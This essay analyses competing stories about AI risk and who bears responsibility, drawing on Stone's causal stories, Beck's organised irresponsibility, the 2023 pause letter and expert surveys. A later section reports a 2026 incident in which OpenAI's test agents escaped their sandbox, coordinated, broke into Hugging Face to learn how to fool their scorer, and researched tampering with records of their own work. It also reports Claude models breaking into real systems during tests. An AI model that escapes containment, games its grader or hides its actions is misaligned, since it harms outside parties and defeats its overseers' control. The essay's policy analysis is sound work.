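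The victims in this story already exist, and include gig workers, artists whose work companies have taken, and people who developed post-traumatic stress disorder while filtering the outputs of AI systems. AI itself is hardly a character. The researchers hold that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders", and object to language that makes software sound as if it has a mind of its own. They want laws that force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate, and they want the people AI affects most to have a say. Some of DAIR's projects put this into practice on a small scale, including a calculator that helps workers estimate how much pay they have lost to employers who use surveillance technology, and an inquiry by 16 data workers from four continents into their own industry.

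AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy organisation, tells a similar story with more interest in the long term. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but refuses to make AGI the sole focus. They complain that many people treat AGI's arrival as a fact and ask only how to align it, when governments could also ask whether they want it. Their remedies are fairly concrete. They want organisations to assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights, and they investigate how systems work in particular places. Before regional elections in Germany, for example, AlgorithmWatch found that chatbots' safeguards against misinformation did not properly protect regional candidates.

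Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also think people remain in charge, but they tell a calmer story. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because an invention has to become a useful product and then organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and courts to be at least as slow with AI, especially where mistakes could do serious harm.

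The dangers here are familiar, such as accidents, misuse and growing inequality. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear drastic remedies, and argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. The heroes are regulators, safety engineers and managers doing their ordinary jobs.

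Fast progress in AI capabilities doesn't refute this account, since the slow part is adoption. A more serious difficulty is that some uses of AI don't depend on adoption by institutions like hospitals and courts. An AI company that automates its own research can use each new system almost immediately because it built the system itself. If this makes the next system much more capable, as *AI 2027* predicts, slow adoption elsewhere may offer less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor hope.

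### Three manifestos side by side

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, closely compare three of these stories, using one text for each camp: MIRI's *The Problem* for people who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto for those who want to accelerate AI, and DAIR's 2022 research philosophy for critics of present harms. They call the stories sociotechnical imaginaries, although it is doubtful whether governments and the public share any of them widely enough to meet Jasanoff's definition. They read each text for its vision of the future, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much power it gives people to change the course of events.

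MIRI wants humanity to survive and sees careless laboratories putting everyone at risk. Andreessen wants humanity to expand and sees regulators and sceptics holding builders back. DAIR wants to repair damage and serve communities that technology has tended to harm, and it sees powerful institutions profiting from people with little power.

In MIRI's account, AI eventually takes over scientific research from humans. Andreessen believes science drives moral as well as material progress. DAIR treats research as a political relationship between researchers and the communities they study, and thinks the right decision is sometimes to build nothing.

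Oldenburg and Papyshev find that MIRI relies on governments and experts coordinating worldwide to change AI's future, Andreessen on entrepreneurs, and DAIR on communities organising from below. But they see the same logic in all three camps, each of which presents the future as heading in a fixed direction that only its own remedy can change. They conclude that this narrows the options for governance, as people who fear extinction push for centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars come to regard reform as futile.

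They then look for similar assumptions in the policies of the European Union and five countries. They point to the 2023 American executive order, which used how much computing power was behind a system as a sign of danger, and to its 2025 successor, which presented AI as a contest for global leadership. They don't claim to know how such ideas reached officials. The similarity might come from lobbying, the press, or officials arriving at similar ideas on their own.

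Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend pragmatism in place of the three stories. Governments would keep records of what AI systems do to people, compensate those who are harmed, test rules on a small scale and revise them. They acknowledge the obvious objection that nobody can revise a rule after extinction. They answer that most AI failures so far have been visible and small enough to learn from, as near misses have been in nuclear power, but they leave open whether the comparison holds. MIRI's argument depends on this point. Pragmatism is therefore less neutral than it looks, because it works well if Narayanan and Kapoor are roughly right about AI but could fail badly if MIRI is right.

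The study's main weakness is that it uses only one text per camp. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this and call their work a snapshot. But they also chose texts in the style of manifestos, which people write to persuade readers that they face a momentous choice, so the shared logic may come from the genre as much as from the camps. Policy papers from the same organisations might have looked less stark. The three texts also have different purposes. MIRI is trying to show what will happen if someone builds superintelligence, while DAIR's research philosophy is largely about how researchers should treat the people they work with, so readers have to infer a forecast from it. The study also leaves out Narayanan and Kapoor's story, which has no single turning point.

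### Are these stories fatalistic?

Oldenburg and Papyshev describe all three texts as deterministic and repeatedly use the word "fatalistic". A fatalist believes that something will happen whatever anyone does. MIRI's tone is close to fatalistic, since it thinks alignment may take several generations of researchers and that the world is very unlikely to have that long. But one of its main claims is that governments can avert the catastrophe, and it explains how.

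Andreessen's writing implies that progress is uncertain, although he describes a spiral of growth that "never ends" and writes as if progress had a will of its own. He says AI can save lives "if we let it", tries to recruit allies against the enemies of progress, and closes by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who calls the future "open, not predetermined".

The label fits DAIR worst. In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and her colleagues described the race to build ever larger systems as a set of decisions that companies make for profit, "not a preordained path". In DAIR's *Towards truly community-centered research*, Gebru objects to the belief that AI is "both inevitable and beyond our control". In its current *Research philosophy*, the institute aims to help communities "refuse, interrogate, and reshape AI systems", which would make little sense if those systems were inevitable.

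Oldenburg and Papyshev note that DAIR alone puts refusal at the centre, and that it doesn't imagine AI as inevitable. They still call it deterministic, because it expects AI to reproduce inequality unless people organise against it. But that prediction is conditional, so it gives people a reason to organise, just as a doctor gives a patient a reason to take antibiotics by saying that an infection will spread without them. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe critical scholars as thinking governance futile, which is odd because the same paragraph credits those scholars with supporting regulation and informing the EU's AI Act.

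The claim about narrowed options is better supported, at least for two of the camps. A government that accepted MIRI's story would have little to decide except how to organise a halt, and one that accepted Andreessen's would mostly have to leave AI development alone. DAIR and AlgorithmWatch leave it more options, including disclosure rules, legal liability, rights assessments and bans on particular systems. Narrowing isn't always a fault, though. A driver approaching a collapsed bridge has one good option, and a friend who shouts "stop" is not being dogmatic. Whether MIRI's call for a halt is similarly justified depends on whether MIRI is right about superintelligence, which a comparison of texts can't establish.

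### People in more than one camp

Many people draw on more than one story. A 2026 Truthdig essay, whose author has worked with Gebru on a critique of Silicon Valley's ideologies, objects to surveillance, deepfakes and employers who force AI on their workers. It also says superintelligence would probably be catastrophic for humanity. The essay describes two routes to extinction. An uncontrolled machine might kill everyone, or a rich elite might turn itself into digital "posthumans" and leave the rest of humanity behind. The first resembles MIRI's story. The essay's main complaint, that nobody asked the public, is closer to DAIR's concerns, but its demand to stop making AI more capable is close to MIRI's.

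Gebru's position is also broader than the usual division suggests. According to UC Davis School of Law's *CILS Presents Dr. Timnit Gebru, DAIR Founder and Executive Director*, she gave a talk on the harms of the quest for AGI, including exploited labour, concentrated power and the safety problems of a system with no defined scope. She urged researchers to build small models for specific tasks. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter her colleagues had attacked, organised a statement against the development of superintelligence. Its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence*, made a recommendation similar to Gebru's. It called for controllable AI tools that solve particular problems in areas such as health and education.

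The statement drew an unusual group of supporters. In *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, Nolan (2025) named a member of the British royal family, a businessman and a former adviser to Donald Trump alongside leading AI researchers. They probably did not have the same future in mind. A short demand can unite people who would never agree on a story, because each can have their own reasons for supporting it.

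The camps also share some ideas. Loi and colleagues, who criticise the attention given to extinction, suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracies, that weaker democracies could fail to coordinate, and that humanity might then be unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this route to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as one through misaligned AI. It closely resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which today's harms are the early stages of the catastrophe.

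The table gives the usual version of each story.

| Story | Plot | Danger | Hero | Remedy | Who must act | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligence escapes control | Human extinction | Cooperating governments | A worldwide halt | All major governments | Before anyone builds superintelligence |
| Gradual loss of power | Institutions stop needing people | Permanent powerlessness | Citizens who keep their influence | Protected human participation | Governments, companies and researchers | Before people lose their leverage |
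| Abundance | Technology and markets end scarcity | Delay | Entrepreneurs and engineers | Free markets | Regulators, by stepping aside | Now |
| Race between states | Rival powers compete for superintelligence | An autocratic winner | The leading democracy | Faster, better-guarded development | The national government | Before the rival succeeds |
| Present harms | Companies profit at others' expense | Exploitation and discrimination | Affected communities | Disclosure, liability and refusal | Legislators and AI companies | Now |
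| Normal technology | AI spreads slowly through society | Accidents, misuse and inequality | Ordinary institutions | Resilience | Regulators and organisations using AI | Over decades |

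## Whom do the stories make responsible?

Each of these stories has someone who must act, and it often isn't whoever caused the danger. In MIRI's story, AI companies create the threat and governments have to stop it, while in DAIR's, companies do the damage and also have to answer for it. People use "responsible" both for whoever caused the danger and for whoever must act, which makes the two easy to confuse.

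Backward-looking responsibility is blame for something that has happened, and forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent something that might happen. The two can fall on different people. A lifeguard has a duty to rescue a swimmer she did nothing to endanger, while the man who pushed the swimmer in may be unable to help because he can't swim. Blaming someone requires knowing what she did and what she could have known at the time, while giving her a duty requires knowing what she is able to do and why the job should fall to her.

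People who warn of a future catastrophe mostly assign duties, since there is no harm yet to blame anyone for. If the harm occurs, others will blame those who neglected these duties, so the warnings help determine who gets blamed.

### Stone's four kinds of cause

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, a 1989 article since reprinted (Stone, 2022), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people put up with a bad situation as long as they regard it as fate. It becomes a political problem when someone persuades them that human beings caused it and could therefore change it. Rival groups compete to explain a harm because an account of its cause, which Stone calls a causal story, also implies who is to blame and who should fix it.

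Stone sorted these stories by asking whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result.

| | Someone intended the result | Nobody intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone guided the action** | Intentional | Inadvertent |
| **Nobody guided the action** | Mechanical | Accidental |

Stone classed machines that run amok as accidents, along with hurricanes and earthquakes. *Developing Causal Stories*, a section of an open textbook on public administration, illustrates intentional causes with cigarette manufacturers who kept selling tobacco after they received evidence that it was harmful.

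An inadvertent cause is an action someone chose that had effects they didn't want. The textbook's example is the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which American legislators passed to close achievement gaps between pupils. Schools then concentrated on the reading and mathematics tests and neglected art, history and music. Stone also counted carelessness and neglect as inadvertent, so the category ranges from honest surprises to conduct close to guilt.

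Mechanical causes are the hardest to grasp. In these cases, a person acts through something that exercises no will of its own, such as a machine designed or trained to produce a certain result, or an official who applies a rule to the letter. The textbook also includes mechanical errors in this category, citing the false missile alert that frightened Hawaii in 2018. A person sent the alert by mistake, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. By Stone's definition, this looks more like an accident or an oversight, since nobody intended the delay. The example does show how people in charge of a faulty machine can shift blame onto it.

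Much of the politics is a dispute over whether a harm was deliberate, careless or accidental. A company accused of doing harm on purpose would rather people saw the harm as careless, or better still, as accidental. Its accusers argue that it was more to blame.

Stone was mainly writing about harms that people already suffer, but a warning about a future disaster can also change which box it falls into, and therefore who is to blame, even if the warning does nothing to prevent it. The people who cause a disaster can fairly call it an accident if nobody had imagined it. That is much harder to claim if experts had publicly warned of it for years, because the disaster will then look like neglect.

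### Two appeals from 2023

Two short texts did much to bring warnings about AI to the public, and they assign responsibility very differently. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) is fairly clear about who should do what. It calls on "all AI labs" to pause, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs don't agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that developers followed them. Developers would also have to work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large amounts of computing power, and legal liability for the harm AI causes.

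The signatories want systems that follow these rules to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Prosecutors have to meet that standard in a criminal court, but under the letter's proposal the builders would have to meet it before they could go ahead.

The letter is less clear about blame. It describes the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race", which makes them sound trapped as much as guilty. It presents no company as a wrongdoer. The main text names OpenAI once and treats it almost as an ally. OpenAI had written that independent review might become important "at some point", and the signatories reply that this time has come.

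The word "we" also changes meaning. At the start it refers to the people who signed. A few lines later it refers to humanity, in questions such as "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" By the end, "we" have succeeded in creating powerful AI, so a few companies' work is presented as everyone's achievement.

The letter leaves out several groups. It contains no demand on the investors who pay for training, the firms that supply chips and computing, or the businesses that use AI. It doesn't name a country, although a race between countries was already a common argument against slowing down. It also gives no part to the people whom existing systems harm, although its first footnote cites the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, whose authors wanted those people at the centre, as DAIR's reply showed. The signatories object to leaving such decisions to "unelected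 tech leaders", although Elon Musk and the head of the company Stability AI are prominent signatories.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement, which its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes in full. The 22-word statement says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It attributes the risk to AI without mentioning anyone who builds it, and it doesn't say who should mitigate the risk. It also sets no deadline and proposes no measures.

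Even the comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war leave companies out. Pandemics usually begin without anyone meaning them to, and governments would fight a nuclear war. A comparison with tobacco or asbestos would have drawn attention to manufacturers. But the organisers may have chosen pandemics and nuclear war for their scale, since neither tobacco nor asbestos threatens to kill everyone.

In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the AI industry and governments around the world needed to confront the risk, and called for new institutions. The release also described dealing with the harm AI was already doing as crucial. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that, according to the statement's preamble, people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement was meant to make this easier.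 The statement achieved that aim, and fewer people would probably have signed it if it had listed duties.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, but none of them appears in the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories to the pause letter. They may have found it easier to agree that someone should act than that their own companies should stop. They may also have thought that a six-month pause was bad policy, which would be a good reason to sign only the statement.

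### Where responsibility goes

The two appeals illustrate some of the ways responsibility shifts away from the people who make decisions about AI. One way is through grammar. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a verb such as "says" presents its subject as an agent. Someone who reads that ChatGPT says Paris is the capital of France may start to imagine a speaker with intentions. Likewise, someone who reads that machines "flood" the internet with propaganda may forget that some people built the machines and others paid for the propaganda. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues noticed the same tendency to give machines agency in the commentary they studied.

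Banning such language would make it hard to describe an AI agent, which does choose steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some autonomy, but whose objectives, limits and conditions of use still come from people. An engineer can then explain what a system was trying to do without blaming it.

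Stories can also shift responsibility to humanity as a whole. If preventing extinction is a "global priority", the duty to act is shared so widely that nobody in particular has failed if nothing is done. This framing isn't always evasive, because some dangers require most governments to act together, and people may have to agree that a problem is shared before they can negotiate a treaty that sets each country's obligations. It becomes a problem if they agree that the danger is shared but never settle those obligations.

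A third kind of story makes the companies themselves responsible, as guardians. The people who build the most powerful systems understand them best, the story goes, so they should be the ones to keep them safe. Loi and colleagues object that companies can use safety research to look responsible while they avoid answering for more immediate harms. They add that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to worry about, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control, and nobody will be left to care about profits if it doesn't.

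This argument overlooks that a company that takes loss of control seriously may have to stop profitable work long before anyone dies. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its largest planned run of one kind was still on hold in late August, and the response had caused significant costs and delays. The stronger objection to guardians is that they decide for themselves how much safety is enough. Regulators send auditors into banks even though a bank's managers also know more about it than anyone else.

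Finally, stories can shift responsibility to rivals. "If we stop, others will not" is an unusual defence because the speaker may admit that the technology is dangerous and that her company is building it. She argues only that stopping would make no difference, or would make things worse because someone less careful would take the lead. On this account, the deciding choice belongs to another company or to China, and either could make the same argument about her company.

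### Is the race an excuse?

In the late 1980s the German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the phrase "organised irresponsibility" for the way industrial societies produce enormous hazards for which nobody has to answer. Suppose a hundred factories release chemicals into a river and a woman downstream falls ill. She can't prove which factory made her ill, each factory may be within its legal limit, and the officials who set the limits were following accepted science. AI also involves many parties. A developer trains a model, a second company supplies the computing power, a third adapts the model into a product, and a customer uses it, so each of them can blame the others for any harm.

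*Global risks and the organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence* (Stilgoe, 2024) applies Beck's phrase to AI. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues that people are imagining AI's risks and responsibilities in ways that serve a "technoscientific elite". He objects to new institutions that presume to know what the public is worried about and to take care of it. He is also sceptical of the research communities formed around AI "safety" and "alignment", because he thinks they accept a mistaken view of where the technology is bound to go. He acknowledges that he takes part in these debates as well as analysing them. The source is a conference abstract of a few sentences, so it gives his position without the evidence for it.

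A defender of the companies could reply that collective-action problems are real. Suppose two companies must each choose whether to slow down or speed ahead. If both slow down, the world is safer and each gets a benefit worth 3. If only one speeds ahead, it takes the market and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both speed ahead, each gets 1. Each company does better by speeding ahead whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down and 1 instead of 0 if the rival speeds ahead. So both speed ahead and get 1, when they could have had 3. The numbers are invented, but overfishing and arms races follow the same pattern, which can arise without anyone being greedy or dishonest.

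*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts on AI risk, describes an industry in which a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost alone, while the benefit goes to society at large. Some of the experts cited race pressures and the advantages of being first as causes of the most severe risks.

The reply excuses less than it seems to. In the example, a company loses by slowing down alone but gains from a rule that slows both companies. An executive who regrets the race and asks for such a rule is trying to end it, but one who regrets the race while lobbying against the rule is using the race as an excuse. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker regulation, which would keep the race going. The pause letter's signatories tried to avoid the problem of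 one lab slowing down alone. They asked all the labs at once for a pause that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to step in if the labs failed to agree.

The example also assumes that the winner survives to collect its payoff of 4. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, the winner won't survive, and a company has no reason to race even if its rival does. People who use the race as a defence are therefore also making a claim about how dangerous the technology is, because they can't consistently believe both that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone and that it is worth building first.

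Stilgoe and his imagined opponent may both be right. Beck thought ordinary rules and incentives could produce organised irresponsibility without anyone planning it, and a race between companies is one such incentive. Stilgoe and his opponent would still disagree about the new safety institutions. An institute that can stop a company from releasing a dangerous system helps to close the gap in responsibility, but if it can only publish advice, Stilgoe's suspicion that it mostly reassures people is harder to dismiss.

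### One break-in, several explanations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face. The harm had already happened, so people could argue about blame as well as duty. Over the next four months the company, outside investigators, journalists and state officials explained the same events in ways that fit different boxes of Stone's grid.

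OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, describing the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test and as going to extreme lengths for a rather narrow goal. This is close to a mechanical explanation, in which a machine carries out the task people gave it but goes too far. The next day, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, attributed to OpenAI the statement that its models "went rogue", a phrase that doesn't appear in OpenAI's post. The phrase suggests that the models decided for themselves, whereas OpenAI's description leads readers to ask who gave them the task. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, included OpenAI's own role, pointing out that the company had told the models to hack, though it hadn't told them to break into another company.

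In its longer account of 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and evidence that AI agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed". If nobody guided the action or intended the result, it was an accident. People in AI safety use "warning shot" for a limited failure that alerts everyone to worse ones, so the natural response is to ask what to do next, not who let it happen. OpenAI listed new duties for itself, including stricter monitoring and clearer rules about who can halt a test. It then wrote that the risks extended beyond OpenAI and would need the attention of "the whole industry".

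Further down, the same post includes facts that support a story less comfortable for OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI had already built monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It now believes that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Training had also rewarded some of the cheating behind the attack. In this story, OpenAI is an inadvertent but fairly blameworthy cause of the attack.

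Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI as early as 27 June. Much of the case for carelessness comes from the company's own disclosures. If the company had published less, it might have found it easier to keep calling the attack an accident.

#### What the agents wanted

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the automated scorer worked, more than stealing answers, whereas OpenAI's July post had described the agents as looking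 for test solutions.

The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they were looking for a way to fool it. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but took part anyway. OpenAI's account mentions others that refused.

The agent's motive matters because it connects the attack to people's decisions. An agent that breaks into a company to learn how a scorer works is pursuing a high score, and developers train agents to get high scores. They also choose what earns a reward, what to do about impossible tasks and whether an agent can give up without penalty. These choices make the attack look much less like an event outside human control, though they don't mean that anyone at OpenAI wanted it.

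It also exposes a difficulty with Stone's grid, which she drew up when only people had purposes. Whether anybody guided the attack on Hugging Face depends on whether agents count. The agents shared out work and followed one another's instructions, so in a sense they guided it, but no person did. If the agents' purposes count, the attack was intentional. If only human purposes count, it was accidental or inadvertent, depending on how careful OpenAI should have been. Counting only human purposes is more useful for assigning responsibility, since nobody can fine an agent or take it to court, but engineers need both interpretations to prevent the next attack.

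METR didn't say who was to blame. Its agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the company's own investigation or its plans for putting things right, and it allowed OpenAI to remove non-public information. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators admitted they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their conclusions. Their report is good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but it offers little on whether managers should have foreseen what happened.

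#### Was it foreseeable?

State officials were more interested in the managers. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The title names the chief executive as well as the company, which makes a failure of systems seem more like one man's failure. Alabama belonged to a group of states that had already confronted OpenAI, and the Iowa Attorney General's statement about that effort cited the company's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe. If the company was unable, it may have been careless to run the test at all, but if it was unwilling, it made a choice and is closer to the cigarette manufacturers. By alleging one or the other, the officials could wait for the evidence before deciding which.

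California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). In Stone's terms, this is an inadvertent cause. The state needs to show only that OpenAI should have expected an attack and didn't do enough to prevent it, not that anyone at the company wanted one.

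The evidence on this point is mixed. The observations in May and the alert in June favour California. So does the nature of the test, since a company that asks its models to break into software has some reason to consider whether they might break into other systems too. In OpenAI's favour, it had tested the barriers around the agents, and the agents got through them using flaws that nobody had known about. It would also have been hard to predict that hundreds of agents would organise themselves. A court might still decide that OpenAI should have foreseen some kind of escape, even if it couldn't have foreseen this one. As of early December, the claim remains an allegation.

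Altman's signature on the extinction statement three years before is weak evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen this attack. It shows that the idea of dangerous AI was not new to him, but someone can believe that AI might one day destroy humanity without expecting a particular test to go wrong in a particular week. The reports from OpenAI's own staff are much stronger evidence.

The "warning shot" may affect the next case more than this one. OpenAI said in August that many other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, would soon have comparable abilities. Whatever a court decides about what happened in July 2026, a developer whose agents do the same thing in 2027 will struggle to argue that it was an accident.

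#### Anthropic's own incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been told their surroundings were simulated, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

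Anthropic held the models partly responsible, even though somebody had set up the tests wrongly and the models had believed what people told them. It judged that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, whereas METR had found that OpenAI's agents did extensive research into tampering with the records of their own work.

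This judgement means that Anthropic, which trained the models, has to answer for their recklessness as well as for the misconfiguration. But "reckless" is also a word for people, and readers who focus on a model's character may pay less attention to whoever connected it to the internet. OpenAI's account carries a similar risk when it describes agents that debated ethics and "walked away". In both cases, the companies' decisions about training and testing put the harm in the inadvertent category. OpenAI's staff didn't act properly on weeks of warning signs, while the known error at the centre of Anthropic's incidents was in how people had set up the tests.

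### Whom the experts would give the duty to

Saeri and colleagues asked experts whom they would hold responsible for AI's risks in general, whereas courts and companies argue about single events. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer questions anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI that acts against human goals, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk they rated, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

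Companies that develop general-purpose AI received median scores of 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts thought that they and AI users were the most vulnerable. One expert argued that giving responsibility to people without power "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". The experts, like the pause letter, assigned comparatively little responsibility to the firms that supply data and computing power, and they thought these firms were among the least vulnerable.

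It is normal for one group to suffer a harm and another to be responsible for preventing it. Airline passengers die in crashes that engineers and regulators have the job of preventing. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation uses compulsory standards, enforcement and legal liability to make the responsible people act, and that for AI such mechanisms are new or missing. They also worry about an "accountability sink", where so many people share responsibility that nobody really has it. This is close to Beck's idea, although they reach it through economics. They would leave the main duty with developers and governments and treat everyone else as an extra layer of defence. But they warn that developers and governments may fail together, since a company under pressure to race may also lobby the government that is supposed to restrain it.

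The experts' answers are about duty, so they don't establish who was to blame for the attack on Hugging Face. They are also a somewhat imprecise guide to duty, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence but asked for a single score. A government might get a 5 because it ought to protect the public, and a developer might get the same score because it creates the danger. The experts may also be more worried than their colleagues, since people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk tend to care about it. Of those surveyed, 79% came from Europe or North America. More data would not resolve all their disagreements, because some questions, such as whether a chip supplier should answer for what others do with its chips, are as much moral as factual.

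### What the companies acknowledge

If developers have the main duty, they might at least be expected to mention the risks. In *Unmitigated?* (October 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues checked whether large companies do. They read public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and from another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognised the risk at all, even without describing a response. They then compared the results with the experts' scores.

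Companies were no more likely to acknowledge a risk when the experts held them responsible for it. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. The mismatch was even greater for businesses that deploy AI. The experts rated their responsibility for risks that arise when many AI agents interact, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, at an average of 4.7 out of 5. About 1% of the deployers in the top 100 acknowledged such risks.

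Vulnerability made more difference than responsibility to whether a company acknowledged a risk. Each extra point in the experts' rating of a sector's vulnerability went with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the chance that a company in that sector acknowledged the risk. Companies therefore seem more willing to discuss how AI might harm them than how their use of it might harm others. This fits earlier research, cited in the study, showing that companies that can choose what to disclose tend to report risks to their own finances and leave out risks to the public. None of the top 100 acknowledged "competitive dynamics", the danger that a race will lead developers to release unsafe systems, although the industry regularly gives rivalry as a reason for not slowing down.

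The study leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek because it covers only companies that were listed on a stock exchange in December 2025. This is a large gap, since these are some of the companies with the most responsibility by the experts' standard, and OpenAI and Anthropic discuss misalignment at length. The 15% figure therefore describes only 13 firms, including Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, and a couple of extra documents could change it noticeably. Company documents also don't prove how a company handles a risk, since it may manage the risk without writing about it, or write about it and do nothing.

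The researchers propose that every large company should report on a few common risks, and on others specific to its sector and its role in developing or using AI. They take some encouragement from climate policy, because after Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% compared with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. But there is no agreed way to measure how much a company adds to a race or to the concentration of power, as there is for carbon dioxide.

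## What makes an AI risk seem urgent?

A problem is urgent when acting later would achieve less than acting now. Severity alone doesn't make it urgent. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but nobody has to deal with that this century, while a burst pipe does far less damage and needs a plumber today. So a company can accept that it has a duty to prevent some harm, even a severe one, and still leave the work for next year.

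Alvial-Palavicino suggests that people often talk about the future in urgent terms partly because modern societies regard it as open and uncertain. This "demands a sense of urgency" whether they see an opportunity in the future or a threat. People wouldn't hurry if they all believed the outcome was fixed, so those who warn about AI have to argue that it is still open but won't be for long.

### Ways of shortening the time left

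The simplest way to make an AI risk seem urgent is to give it a date. Readers can compare 2027 with the next election or the time it takes to pass a law, which they can't do if they hear only that superintelligence might arrive "one day." Investors need dates too. Vesti.bg's *Изтекло писмо за ИИ*, a Bulgarian news report, describes a leaked letter to investors from late November 2026 in which Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AGI within eighteen months of the middle of 2027.

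A point of no return brings the deadline for action closer, because the last chance to prevent a disaster may come well before the disaster. A crew drifting towards a waterfall has to start rowing while the current is still weak enough to row against. In November 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that humanity would pass such a point by 2030 at about 50%, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Six years later, Zvi thought it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity would pass it during 2027. Claims like these are hard to check even afterwards, because life could still look normal after the point had passed.

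Accelerating progress makes an AI risk seem more urgent because more can change in each month left to respond. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, measures this acceleration with a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of ordinary research on algorithms that a company completes in one week with AI's help. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 10 by June. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold. If that pace held, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after ten years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. *AI 2027* says the acceleration wouldn't last forever, since research eventually runs into diminishing returns and physical limits.

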